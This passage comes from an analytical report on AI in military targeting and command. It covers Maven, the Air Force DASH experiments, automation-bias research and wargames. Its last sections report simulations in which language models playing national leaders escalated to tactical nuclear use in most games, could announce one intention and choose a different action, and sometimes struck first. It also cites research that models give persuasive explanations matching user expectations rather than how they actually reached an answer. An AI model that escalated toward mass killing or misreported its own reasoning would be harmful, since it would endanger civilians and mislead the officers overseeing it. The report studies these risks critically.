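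CSIS goes further and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. The available test results give some reason to doubt this. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an undated newsletter item, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven did worse outside the desert landscapes that dominated its training data. These results are probably out of date, but they illustrate how output can rise while quality falls. If analysts examine 100 objects in the time that the software examines 1,000, the analysts identify 84 and fail on 16, while the software identifies 600 and fails on 400. If many of those failures are wrong labels, the people freed by the software will have a lot of checking to do.

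### Ukraine in 2022

Manson's account of the war in Ukraine shows how the gains came about. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the US military's European Command set up a targeting cell with people from the 18th Airborne Corps. The vision models were poor at first, because nobody had trained them on Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans collected more satellite images, asked companies such as Microsoft for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight on the long column of tanks trying to reach Kyiv. The software then began to find Russian equipment, and the Americans passed the locations to Ukrainian forces, sometimes within seconds of a Ukrainian strike. They called these locations "points of information", a term chosen to stay just short of the legal definition of a target.

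Manson also describes how the Americans analysed social media posts to judge whether people in parts of Ukraine were losing the will to resist. This helped them decide where to direct support, and helped Ukraine decide where to send its limited troops and ammunition. The gain had little to do with speed. In Boyd's terms, it was a gain in orientation, the step he thought mattered most.

The case is good evidence that a staff can adapt a weak system quickly during a war and that an ally can use the results, but much weaker evidence that the system affected the war's outcome. Manson says the system still wasn't good enough in Ukraine, although the Americans found it very helpful. When Bateman asked her whether such tools had kept Ukraine in the fight longer or gained it territory, she replied that hitting targets faster is different from succeeding strategically. She did not cite a battle that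 the software had changed.

### What a count of targets leaves out

The figures from Iran have no comparison group. Manson notes that the high number of strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI". More aircraft, longer preparation, a weaker defence or a wider definition of a target could all raise the count. To isolate Maven's effect, an armed force would have to give similar staffs the same forces and list of possible targets, let only some use Maven, and have outsiders check the results. It would have to count wrong targets and dead civilians as well as successful strikes.

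The number of strikes is also weak evidence of whether the United States was winning. Klare reports that American officials valued the speed because it stopped Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. Counting the missiles Iran could still launch each week would be one way to test that claim, but the total of 13,000 strikes does not test it. An army that hits 100 launchers and misses the 20 that matter has a higher count than one that hits only those 20.

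In early April, after more than 12,000 strikes, Manson said that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran. She also cited the former defence secretary Jim Mattis, who had warned that hitting targets cannot replace strategy. In Defense One, the journalist Shashank Joshi made the same criticism, saying he saw operational excellence but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the purpose of the war. Supporters can fairly reply that targeting software should be judged on its targeting, and that a poor war plan is the fault of the people who made it. But this reply weakens the case for the software, because the break-even calculation counts faster strikes as a gain only if they shorten the war, protect someone or achieve something worth having.

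### "Accept, accept, accept"

Reports that checking has weakened have as little evidence behind them as the claims of success, but they point to a real danger. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. GZERO Media gives no date or place, so the episode may have nothing to do with Iran. It is also only one man's experience, and accepting a candidate early in the process is not the same as ordering a strike on it. Manson claims more broadly that the steps before a commander's decision now move so fast that the ability to verify them is eroding.

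Early users, by contrast, distrusted the software. When the project sent its first algorithms to Somalia, the labels flickered on and off and marked almost everything, and analysts soon stopped using the algorithms. Later, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, and some sceptics changed their minds. That is a real gain in detection, and it helps explain how doubtful users come to trust the software.

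The amount of checking possible depends on the number of people as well as the speed of the software. Suppose 20 people each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets.

| Targets to review in a day | Time for each, 20 people | Time for each, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 28 minutes | 47 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Even the small cell of 20 has time to look seriously at each of the 340 targets struck on an average day in Iran. It would have almost no time to do so if it also had to handle every candidate target the software can process. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. That would leave each member of the cell 72 seconds per decision. A headquarters can still check targets carefully if it cuts its staff or multiplies its targets, but hardly if it does both.

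RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. The strike on a school in Minab has made the question urgent, although officials attributed the strike to human error. Klare quotes a researcher at Chatham House, a London research institute, who fears that human approval could become a formality. Stanley instead expects people and machines to catch each other's mistakes. Manson says Maven tags each piece of data, so investigators could later trace how a target was chosen. But she points out that the military would have to disclose how long each decision took and how many sources supported it before anyone could judge whether the checking is adequate.

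### A war without two equal sides

The Iran campaign cannot show whether faster command endangers peace between equals like those in Schelling's game. Iran could hurt American forces, but it had no nuclear weapons and could not have disarmed the United States, so the United States had little reason to fear striking second. Iran had much more reason to fear it. But the United States and Israel attacked first, so nobody knows whether the threat of fast targeting would have led Iran to attack pre-emptively.

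A flash war also requires automated forces on both sides, and according to Manson, there has not yet been a war in which both sides use AI faster than people can think. The absence of nuclear escalation in Iran is not reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

The target list may be the most worrying part of the evidence. According to the White House count reported by Klare, American forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets, the kinds of target Posen warned about. Hitting them carried no nuclear danger in Iran, but in a war with Russia or China some such targets would also serve the nuclear forces. A staff that had learned in Iran to strike them early and quickly could then cause inadvertent escalation even if it made no mistakes.

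The war in Ukraine comes a little closer to testing the risk of nuclear escalation, because Russia has nuclear weapons and American software helped find its tanks. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. But the Americans left the firing to Ukraine and worried about what they could legally call a target, and the tanks near Kyiv were not part of Russia's nuclear deterrent. At most, the case suggests that AI-assisted targeting of a nuclear power's army need not lead to nuclear war when those assisting deliberately limit their role.

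### Data centres as targets

Stanley told Congress that Iran attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles in the early days of the war. He did not say how much damage the attacks did or whether the buildings held any military data. He inferred that America's adversaries can compete only by "controlling the means of AI production", and used the attacks to argue for new military data centres. Iran may have had simpler motives, such as putting economic pressure on its neighbours.

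Even so, automated command gives an enemy a military reason to attack such places. RUSI notes that Amazon's cloud service hosts Maven. A building that serves banks and hospitals may also serve a targeting staff, and an attacker may be unable to tell whether it does. Striking it could bring another country into the war and harm uninvolved civilians. If an army's command depends on a few such buildings, its enemy gains more by striking first, so the army also risks more by waiting.

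Part of the American response would reduce this danger. Besides large national and regional centres, Stanley plans small units that can work without any outside connection and are easy to move or replace. Many small computers are harder to destroy than one large building, so an attack on American command would be less rewarding, provided that staffs can still work when the large centres are gone.

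### The strike on Iran's leaders

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Craig Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer who studies war, says in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) that without AI this would have been "impossible, or almost impossible, to do in that way". If he is right, automated command has made it easier to kill a country's leaders at the start of a war. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared such an attack.

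The evidence for the claim is weak. Jones spoke as an outside expert three days after the war began, and he cited no record of how anyone found Khamenei or planned the attack. He based the claim on the speed and volume of the strikes as a whole, which he said he "thinks" AI enabled. Killing one leader depends mainly on knowing where he will be. In 1943 American pilots shot down the aircraft carrying Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's fleet, because codebreakers had read his itinerary. Software might have found a similar clue about Khamenei, but a human source or a single intercepted call could also have provided it. To settle the matter, historians would need to see the intelligence behind the strike and estimate how long the same work would have taken without Maven.

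Other governments will act before historians establish whether software helped kill Khamenei. A ruler who believes it did has the same reason to automate retaliation as the Soviet leaders had, even if that belief is wrong.

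## Experiments on how staffs and officers use automated advice

The strike counts from Iran have no comparison group. An experiment can supply one by giving people similar problems with and without software. The US Air Force did this in 2025 in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In sprints of about two weeks, software companies and a military coding team built planning tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat. Most of the published results come from press releases by the Air Force, which wants the tools, ran the tests and chose which figures to publish.

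### Seconds against minutes

In the first sprint, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers worked out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable against something on the battlefield, an early step in planning. They worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The second sprint was about matching weapons to targets (U.S. Department of War, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). British crews also took part in the third, where the task was to produce full courses of action for problems such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

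| Sprint | Task | Speed with software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Identify possible actions | Decision time fell to a seventh | Three times as many valid solutions; error rate "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds per recommendation | Accuracy "on par" with people's |
| DASH 3 | Produce courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

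In the first sprint, the crews always worked without the aid before they worked with it, so practice may explain some of their gain in speed, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain.

The difference in quality in the third sprint is less certain. The Air Force judged the plans itself and published only the best tool's score, not the other tools' scores. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, listed further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, which the people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the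 best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance beforehand so that its software could use them.

The result is therefore good evidence about crews facing an unfamiliar problem in a hurry, which happens in war, but it doesn't show how the tool would compare with an experienced crew doing familiar work. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

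### Plans that would not work

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same programme, was more reserved than the press releases. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that in the second sprint the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But he added that not all of the software's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he explained that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better.

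Claude's remarks don't contradict the claim that the software was as accurate as people, because people's plans also fail. Suppose that 70 per cent of plans from either source would work. The Department of War gives that figure for one tool, before a correction that would have raised it above 90 per cent. At that rate, three of the software's ten plans would fail, and about one of the three human plans, so the staff would have three times as many bad plans to find. The software's bad plans are also harder to find, because nobody on the staff wrote them and the mistakes are subtle.

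Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's output. In practice she would read only the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so its ranking would matter much more than the number of options.

The 97 per cent figure in the third sprint is not evidence that developers had solved problems like the cloud, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund's team observed no "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes make up, but a plan without them can still include a weapon unsuited to cloud.

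### Rehearsing one plan or making six

In April 2026, a brigade of the army's 101st Airborne Division used language models it had trained on military doctrine in a large exercise at Fort Polk in Louisiana. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that the brigade did not use them to develop courses of action, because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* describes a similar weakness in Donovan, a commercial chatbot for military users, which guessed how long units would take to move instead of calculating it. Bell's experience differs from the DASH results but doesn't contradict them, because the companies in Las Vegas had built tools for one planning task, whereas the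 brigade was using more general ones.

The brigade used AI to analyse its missions, draft orders and process more than 25,000 battlefield reports in ten days. It could send its battalions a warning order within half an hour of receiving the division's orders. In a defensive battle, the battalions finished their own orders 72 hours early. They spent the extra days rehearsing and building more obstacles, and the defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempted breach by robots. Bell was describing his own unit, and no similar brigade fought the same battle without AI. But if his account is right, the battalions used the time saved on paperwork to test and improve the plan.

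In an Air Force trial the following month, a team used the time to complete more tasks. The trial combined the software from the three earlier sprints. Captain Adam Sochia said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). With the software, they completed five or six in that time. Henley reports that the plans also improved during the second week, but gives no error rate. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the 2025 sprints, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision and that the number of decisions available was growing "faster and faster".

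A hypothetical example shows why this choice matters. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw. One staff makes one plan an hour, uses the time it has saved for checking, and catches nine flaws in ten. Over 50 hours, it issues 40 sound orders and one flawed one. A second staff makes six plans an hour and catches half the flaws, so over the same period it issues 240 sound orders and 30 flawed ones. In an artillery battle, the extra sound orders may well outweigh the extra flawed ones, but in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, a single flawed order could do more harm than all the sound ones do good.

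The Air Force has since held another sprint, in which a member of the Space Force led the crew using the tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or errors. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make it harder to tell how often the software is wrong.

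### Missed events and false instructions

The DASH releases do not report how often people accepted bad advice. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s and distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction despite better evidence. The standard experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same study.

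Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when gauges entered a danger zone, and responded when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a false instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

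| Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 in the third row is the total minus the other averages. Unaided students missed almost none of the six events that the aid failed to report, while aided students missed about two in five. Aided students also followed almost two-thirds of the false instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

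The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated such results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. The aid was therefore worth having if all mistakes were equally serious, but it would have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one. Software that helps a staff find supply lorries could easily be worth having by this measure, while a warning system could easily do more harm than good if it improved routine tracking but made officers more likely to believe a false report of a missile attack.

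Overconfidence does not fully explain the errors. The aid was 94 per cent reliable both in reporting events and in giving instructions. The students underestimated it, putting each figure at about 82 per cent on average, but still followed most of its false instructions. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. These results are a problem for Horowitz's theory that the danger depends on the gap between a system's actual and perceived performance, because an officer can doubt a system in general and still not check a particular alert.

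### Students, the public and cadets

The students had little reason to care about the result, since they took part for course credit and no lives were at stake. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found complacency among experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not overcome it. The complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated one for a person's attention. Headquarters staff usually face such competing tasks in battle, as did the students, who had to keep hold of the joystick throughout.

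In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how experience with AI affects people's use of automated advice. They gave an identification task set in a national security context to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. The advice came from either a person or an AI system, which the researchers described as highly competent or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to accept too much of it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and people's general trust in AI also affected the results.

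The curve suggests that a short introduction to AI might make a sceptical officer gullible, but the study can't show that teaching has this effect, because the participants already differed in experience, and probably in age, education and profession too. Presumably few of them had been trained to make military decisions. The rejection that Horowitz and Kahn found does occur among professionals. The War Zone reports that in earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

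*What is Human in Judgment?*, an April 2026 preprint, compares members of the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The researchers claim that this is the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. They conclude that armed forces that want AI will not necessarily use flawed systems, and that training can reduce the risk.

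This is the best experimental evidence against the critics, since most of the older studies tested civilians. But the academy selects its students as well as training them, so comparing them with the public cannot show how much of the difference comes from training. The participants were also at an academy, not on a targeting staff ten nights into a war. The paper points out that a military can adopt a bad system because of decisions at the top, even if no individual operator shows automation bias. It suggests testing this with teams in a laboratory.

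### Remedies on trial

A second experiment in Skitka's report tested several remedies on the same simulator with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, another learned that they must, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

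Only the explanation of the errors helped. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, about a third fewer than the first group's 3.8. The explanation did not reduce errors of omission. The order to verify and the on-screen prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error.

Adding a second person did not help either, although the second student in each pair had to solve arithmetic problems while also watching the instruments. Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. This matters for plans that rely on adding reviewers, because two officers who watch the same screen and defer to the same machine are not independent checks.

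Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias*, participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried a similar approach with airline-type pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer mistakes. But the researchers had not assigned that feeling, so careful pilots may simply both check more and feel more responsible.

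Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it encourages organisations to blame the user and respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. A person who misses what an alarm system missed may never have decided to trust it. The alarm's silence may have changed where she looked, in which case telling her to be more sceptical won't help much. Giving her another task that makes her look at the raw data might work better.

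In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET report, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn that large language models can generate reasons for a recommendation that match what the user expects rather than how the model reached it. They cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. An officer who asks why a building is on the target list may therefore receive a persuasive argument instead of the independent check she needs.

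Confidence scores may have a similar limit, though direct experiments with officers are lacking. An officer who sees a score of 80 per cent learns that the software is sometimes wrong, but Skitka's students already believed that, and the belief didn't lead them to check the gauges.

### Does approval still mean anything at high volume?

Together, these experiments support keeping a human approval step under certain conditions. People can catch a machine's errors if they have separate evidence, know what kinds of error to expect and have time to look. As the number of recommendations rises, people have less time for each one and more competing tasks, and complacency appears when tasks compete for attention. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also argue that recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. But no experiment described here has found how many recommendations it takes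 for approval to become a formality, and the number will probably differ between checking a fuel calculation and judging whether a building is a school.

An officer's own account is weak evidence that she checked the automated advice. Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots later described how they had reached a decision, they were likely to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there. Honest witnesses could make the same mistake in an inquiry into a mistaken strike. Logs of what an officer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence.

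A military could find the limit without a war by planting known flaws in some of the software's recommendations and varying how many recommendations a staff must handle in an hour. Counting the flawed plans that the staff approves would show how quickly its checking deteriorates as the workload rises. The DASH sprints measured the speed of planning and the quality of the plans, and Skitka's experiments measured whether people caught a machine's errors. The debate most needs a trial that measures all three, with experienced officers, realistic data and judges who neither built nor ordered the software. The stakes would still be artificial, but armies already accept that limitation in their exercises.

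### Where the advice is likely to be good

Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to consider a system's scope, its data, and how people use it. The software should do a well-defined task in conditions like those in which its developers trained and tested it. A program trained to recognise flooded buildings in Houston, for example, may not recognise them in Germany or Russia. The software also needs enough relevant data, which is often lacking for war because combat is rare and opponents hide their forces or deceive sensors. Its users need to understand what they and the software can and cannot do together.

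Matching a weapon to a target meets the first two conditions fairly well, because range, fuel and flight time follow physical laws and an air force can test its own missiles. Forecasting what an enemy will do next meets neither condition. Probasco and colleagues compare it to predicting a coin toss. Many tosses can establish that the coin is fair, but they don't make the next toss predictable. They also note that few military models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics.

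The DASH results therefore give good reason to expect faster, and perhaps better, planning of strikes, but no reason to expect better judgements about whether a rival is preparing to attack, on which crisis stability depends. Companies often sell both functions in one product, and a commander who has found the product reliable on fuel and routes may also trust it on a rival's intentions. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to extend their use of general-purpose chatbots in this way without noticing.

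Their main remedy is to authorise each system for a particular time, place and purpose, and to withdraw it when conditions change. They cite the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire by itself, though crews enable that setting only under strict conditions. They would also require operators of systems involved in lethal decisions to pass examinations, and would keep recertifying whole units. Skitka's results only partly support the training, because training reduced one kind of error and left the other unchanged. Recertifying units looks more promising, because it would test the people and the software together and could do so under a wartime workload.

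Probasco and colleagues also warn commanders about pressure to "do more with less" and argue that the speed and number of decisions should depend on the risk and on the quality of the tools. By that standard, Sochia's team could reasonably plan six routine missions in the time it once took to plan one. But if one of the six involved a radar that might also serve a rival's nuclear forces, the team should spend most of that time on that mission.

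They propose that armed forces record failures and publish some of the reports, partly so that other governments can recognise a malfunction that might otherwise look aggressive. Few militaries will want to reveal faults in their command software, because an enemy could exploit them. But if a malfunction suddenly sends missile launchers out of their barracks, a rival that has never heard of such faults has little reason to believe that one is the cause.

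## Wargames and simulated crises

None of the planning experiments asked anyone to decide whether to start or widen a war. Analysts study that decision mainly through wargames, in which people play the leaders or commanders in an invented crisis and referees work out the consequences of their moves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that games have long served as a substitute for observing nuclear wars between states, since there are none to observe. Games with human players provide evidence about how people handle automated forces. Researchers have recently also run simulated crises in which language models make every decision, but these mainly provide evidence about the models.

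### People commanding machines

RAND's exploratory study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) drew on a wargame set in an imagined future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance its power, and all four had autonomous weapons and AI. Yuna Wong, a co-author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

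The fighting in the game escalated until it killed people, and Wong says that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

RAND also found that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones. A government has more reason to hesitate before shooting down a bomber with four people aboard than a drone, because it must expect retaliation. Attacking a crew would also make the crisis much harder to contain. Uncrewed forces may therefore make a first clash more likely but less serious, and one game isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

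Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve. Schelling's work on commitment suggests why this might succeed. A commander who announces that her drones will fire automatically at anyone who crosses a line has made it harder to back down, so the threat is more believable. But the rival has to believe that she changed the setting, which is hard to check. She has also left the decision to fire to a machine at a time when a mistake would do the most damage.

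The speed of the autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game. According to Wong, the machines escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If a government turns a destroyer around to show that it wants to talk, an officer who has followed the diplomacy may recognise the gesture, but a program that tracks only positions and weapon ranges may record a ship moving within range of a different target.

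One game can show that such a chain of events is conceivable, and it can reveal dangers that nobody had thought of, which Wong sees as a strength of the method. But how often the chain would occur remains unknown, because after a single game that escalates, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of escalation runs from 5 to 100 per cent. Without a matching game played with crewed forces alone, nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the machines. The designers or referees of any such game also have to decide how automated forces react, so their assumptions can produce the escalation.

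### A rival with unknown software

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from early 2023 that came closer to an experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, led Green State in a crisis with Purple State, another nuclear power, over Green's small ally. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that it told only one group how extensively Purple used AI in its military and government. Purple followed a script. After an initial crisis, it attacked the ally's bases and killed four of Green's military advisers, then struck Green's own early-warning radars and satellites.

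In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure. CSIS argues that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The result is too weak to support that conclusion. CSIS compared players who knew about a rival's AI with players who did not, so the games did not test whether a rival with AI is more dangerous than one without. If each group had about 15 players, a statistical test would reliably have detected only a very large difference, such as 25 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other choosing a particular response. Purple also escalated whatever the players did, so the games could not measure whether AI made the crisis worse.

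The players' discussions are more informative. The group that didn't know Purple's capabilities made more diplomatic approaches, hoping to reduce uncertainty. The group that knew wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, although some feared Purple's automated warning systems might misread the deployment. CSIS also warns that a state attacking a rival's command network must avoid blinding the rival and setting off an automatic response like Perimeter's.

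Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, helped develop another game, which Breaking Defense has described. In it, large American and Chinese forces of uncrewed submarines, boats and drones meet in a South China Sea crisis. Some of these systems run on AI, and people control others remotely. Remote control keeps a person in charge of the weapon but sharply limits what the operator can perceive, even when the radio link works.

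RAND and CSIS studied how people behave when they command automated forces or face a rival's, but not how they respond when a machine recommends escalation. The evidence on what a language model might recommend comes from simulations without human players.

### Language models as heads of government

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play through crises that lasted 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design, in which one model played all eight countries in each run and chose from 27 actions, including peace talks and nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over a whole run. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train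 it to produce the kind they prefer.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by how the scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues later tested seven models on 400 scenarios. As Elbaum and Panter report, the small model Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

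Kenneth Payne of King's College London then built a longer contest for three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The models led two invented nuclear powers, one with the stronger nuclear arsenal and the other with a much larger army. Each turn had three phases:

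1. Reflect: the model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge both.
2. Forecast: it predicts the opponent's next move and states its confidence.
3. Act: it announces an intention and then chooses an action, which may be different.

Both sides moved at the same time. Each chose from 30 options on an "escalation ladder", an idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war and limited nuclear strikes to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave the models a description of each option but not the number used to rank it.

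### Twenty-one nuclear crises

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. In the only game without tactical nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons.

The percentages in the table are shares of each model's 14 appearances as a leader. The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.

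| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The 95 per cent figure may somewhat overstate actual nuclear use. Payne counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats. Three times, a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

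Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung of the escalation ladder, and a random accident built into the simulation raised its action to full nuclear war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of such an accident, and only the side whose action was escalated knew it was unintended. At 10 per cent, a state that takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Payne chose these rates, so they are not estimates of real ones, but a state near the top of the ladder has little room for a mistake whatever the accident rate.

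No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The models did return their forces to the starting line 45 times, about 7 per cent of all choices, which in many real disputes would be a considerable climb-down. Payne's conclusion that they never chose accommodation or withdrawal is therefore slightly too strong.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom led the other side to de-escalate. Opponents did so after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of a limited strike.

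### Deadlines, scores and briefings

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. The median of the highest rung it reached in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war. Opponents that had seen it hold back were unprepared. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort just before GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes.

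The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time available to think about each one, so these results are not evidence about shrinking decision time. They also meant that a move on the last turn had no later consequences. In a contest over mineral deposits, the side with more territory at the end of turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, used a nuclear weapon and won, and nobody could retaliate. A real government would still have to face the consequences the next day. The games with deadlines also had different and often more frightening briefings, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

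His scoring rewarded escalation too. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded while its opponent kept escalating therefore lost territory, and deaths did not affect who won. Escalating was often a reasonable way to play, even with a perfect understanding of the game.

In one scenario, the briefing also told the models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In Schelling's game, this is like telling a leader that they would lose little by striking first and everything by waiting, and that the enemy is almost certain to attack. A rational player would strike if they believed this. In one game, Gemini struck by the fourth turn. In another, Claude was sceptical of the warning because the intelligence had significant gaps. It opened by returning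 its forces to the starting line, and later won.

The choice of model seems to matter as well as the briefing. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in a game of 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 with the same briefing avoided nuclear use for 40 turns. There was only one game of each kind, but the difference is large.

### Evidence about models or about war

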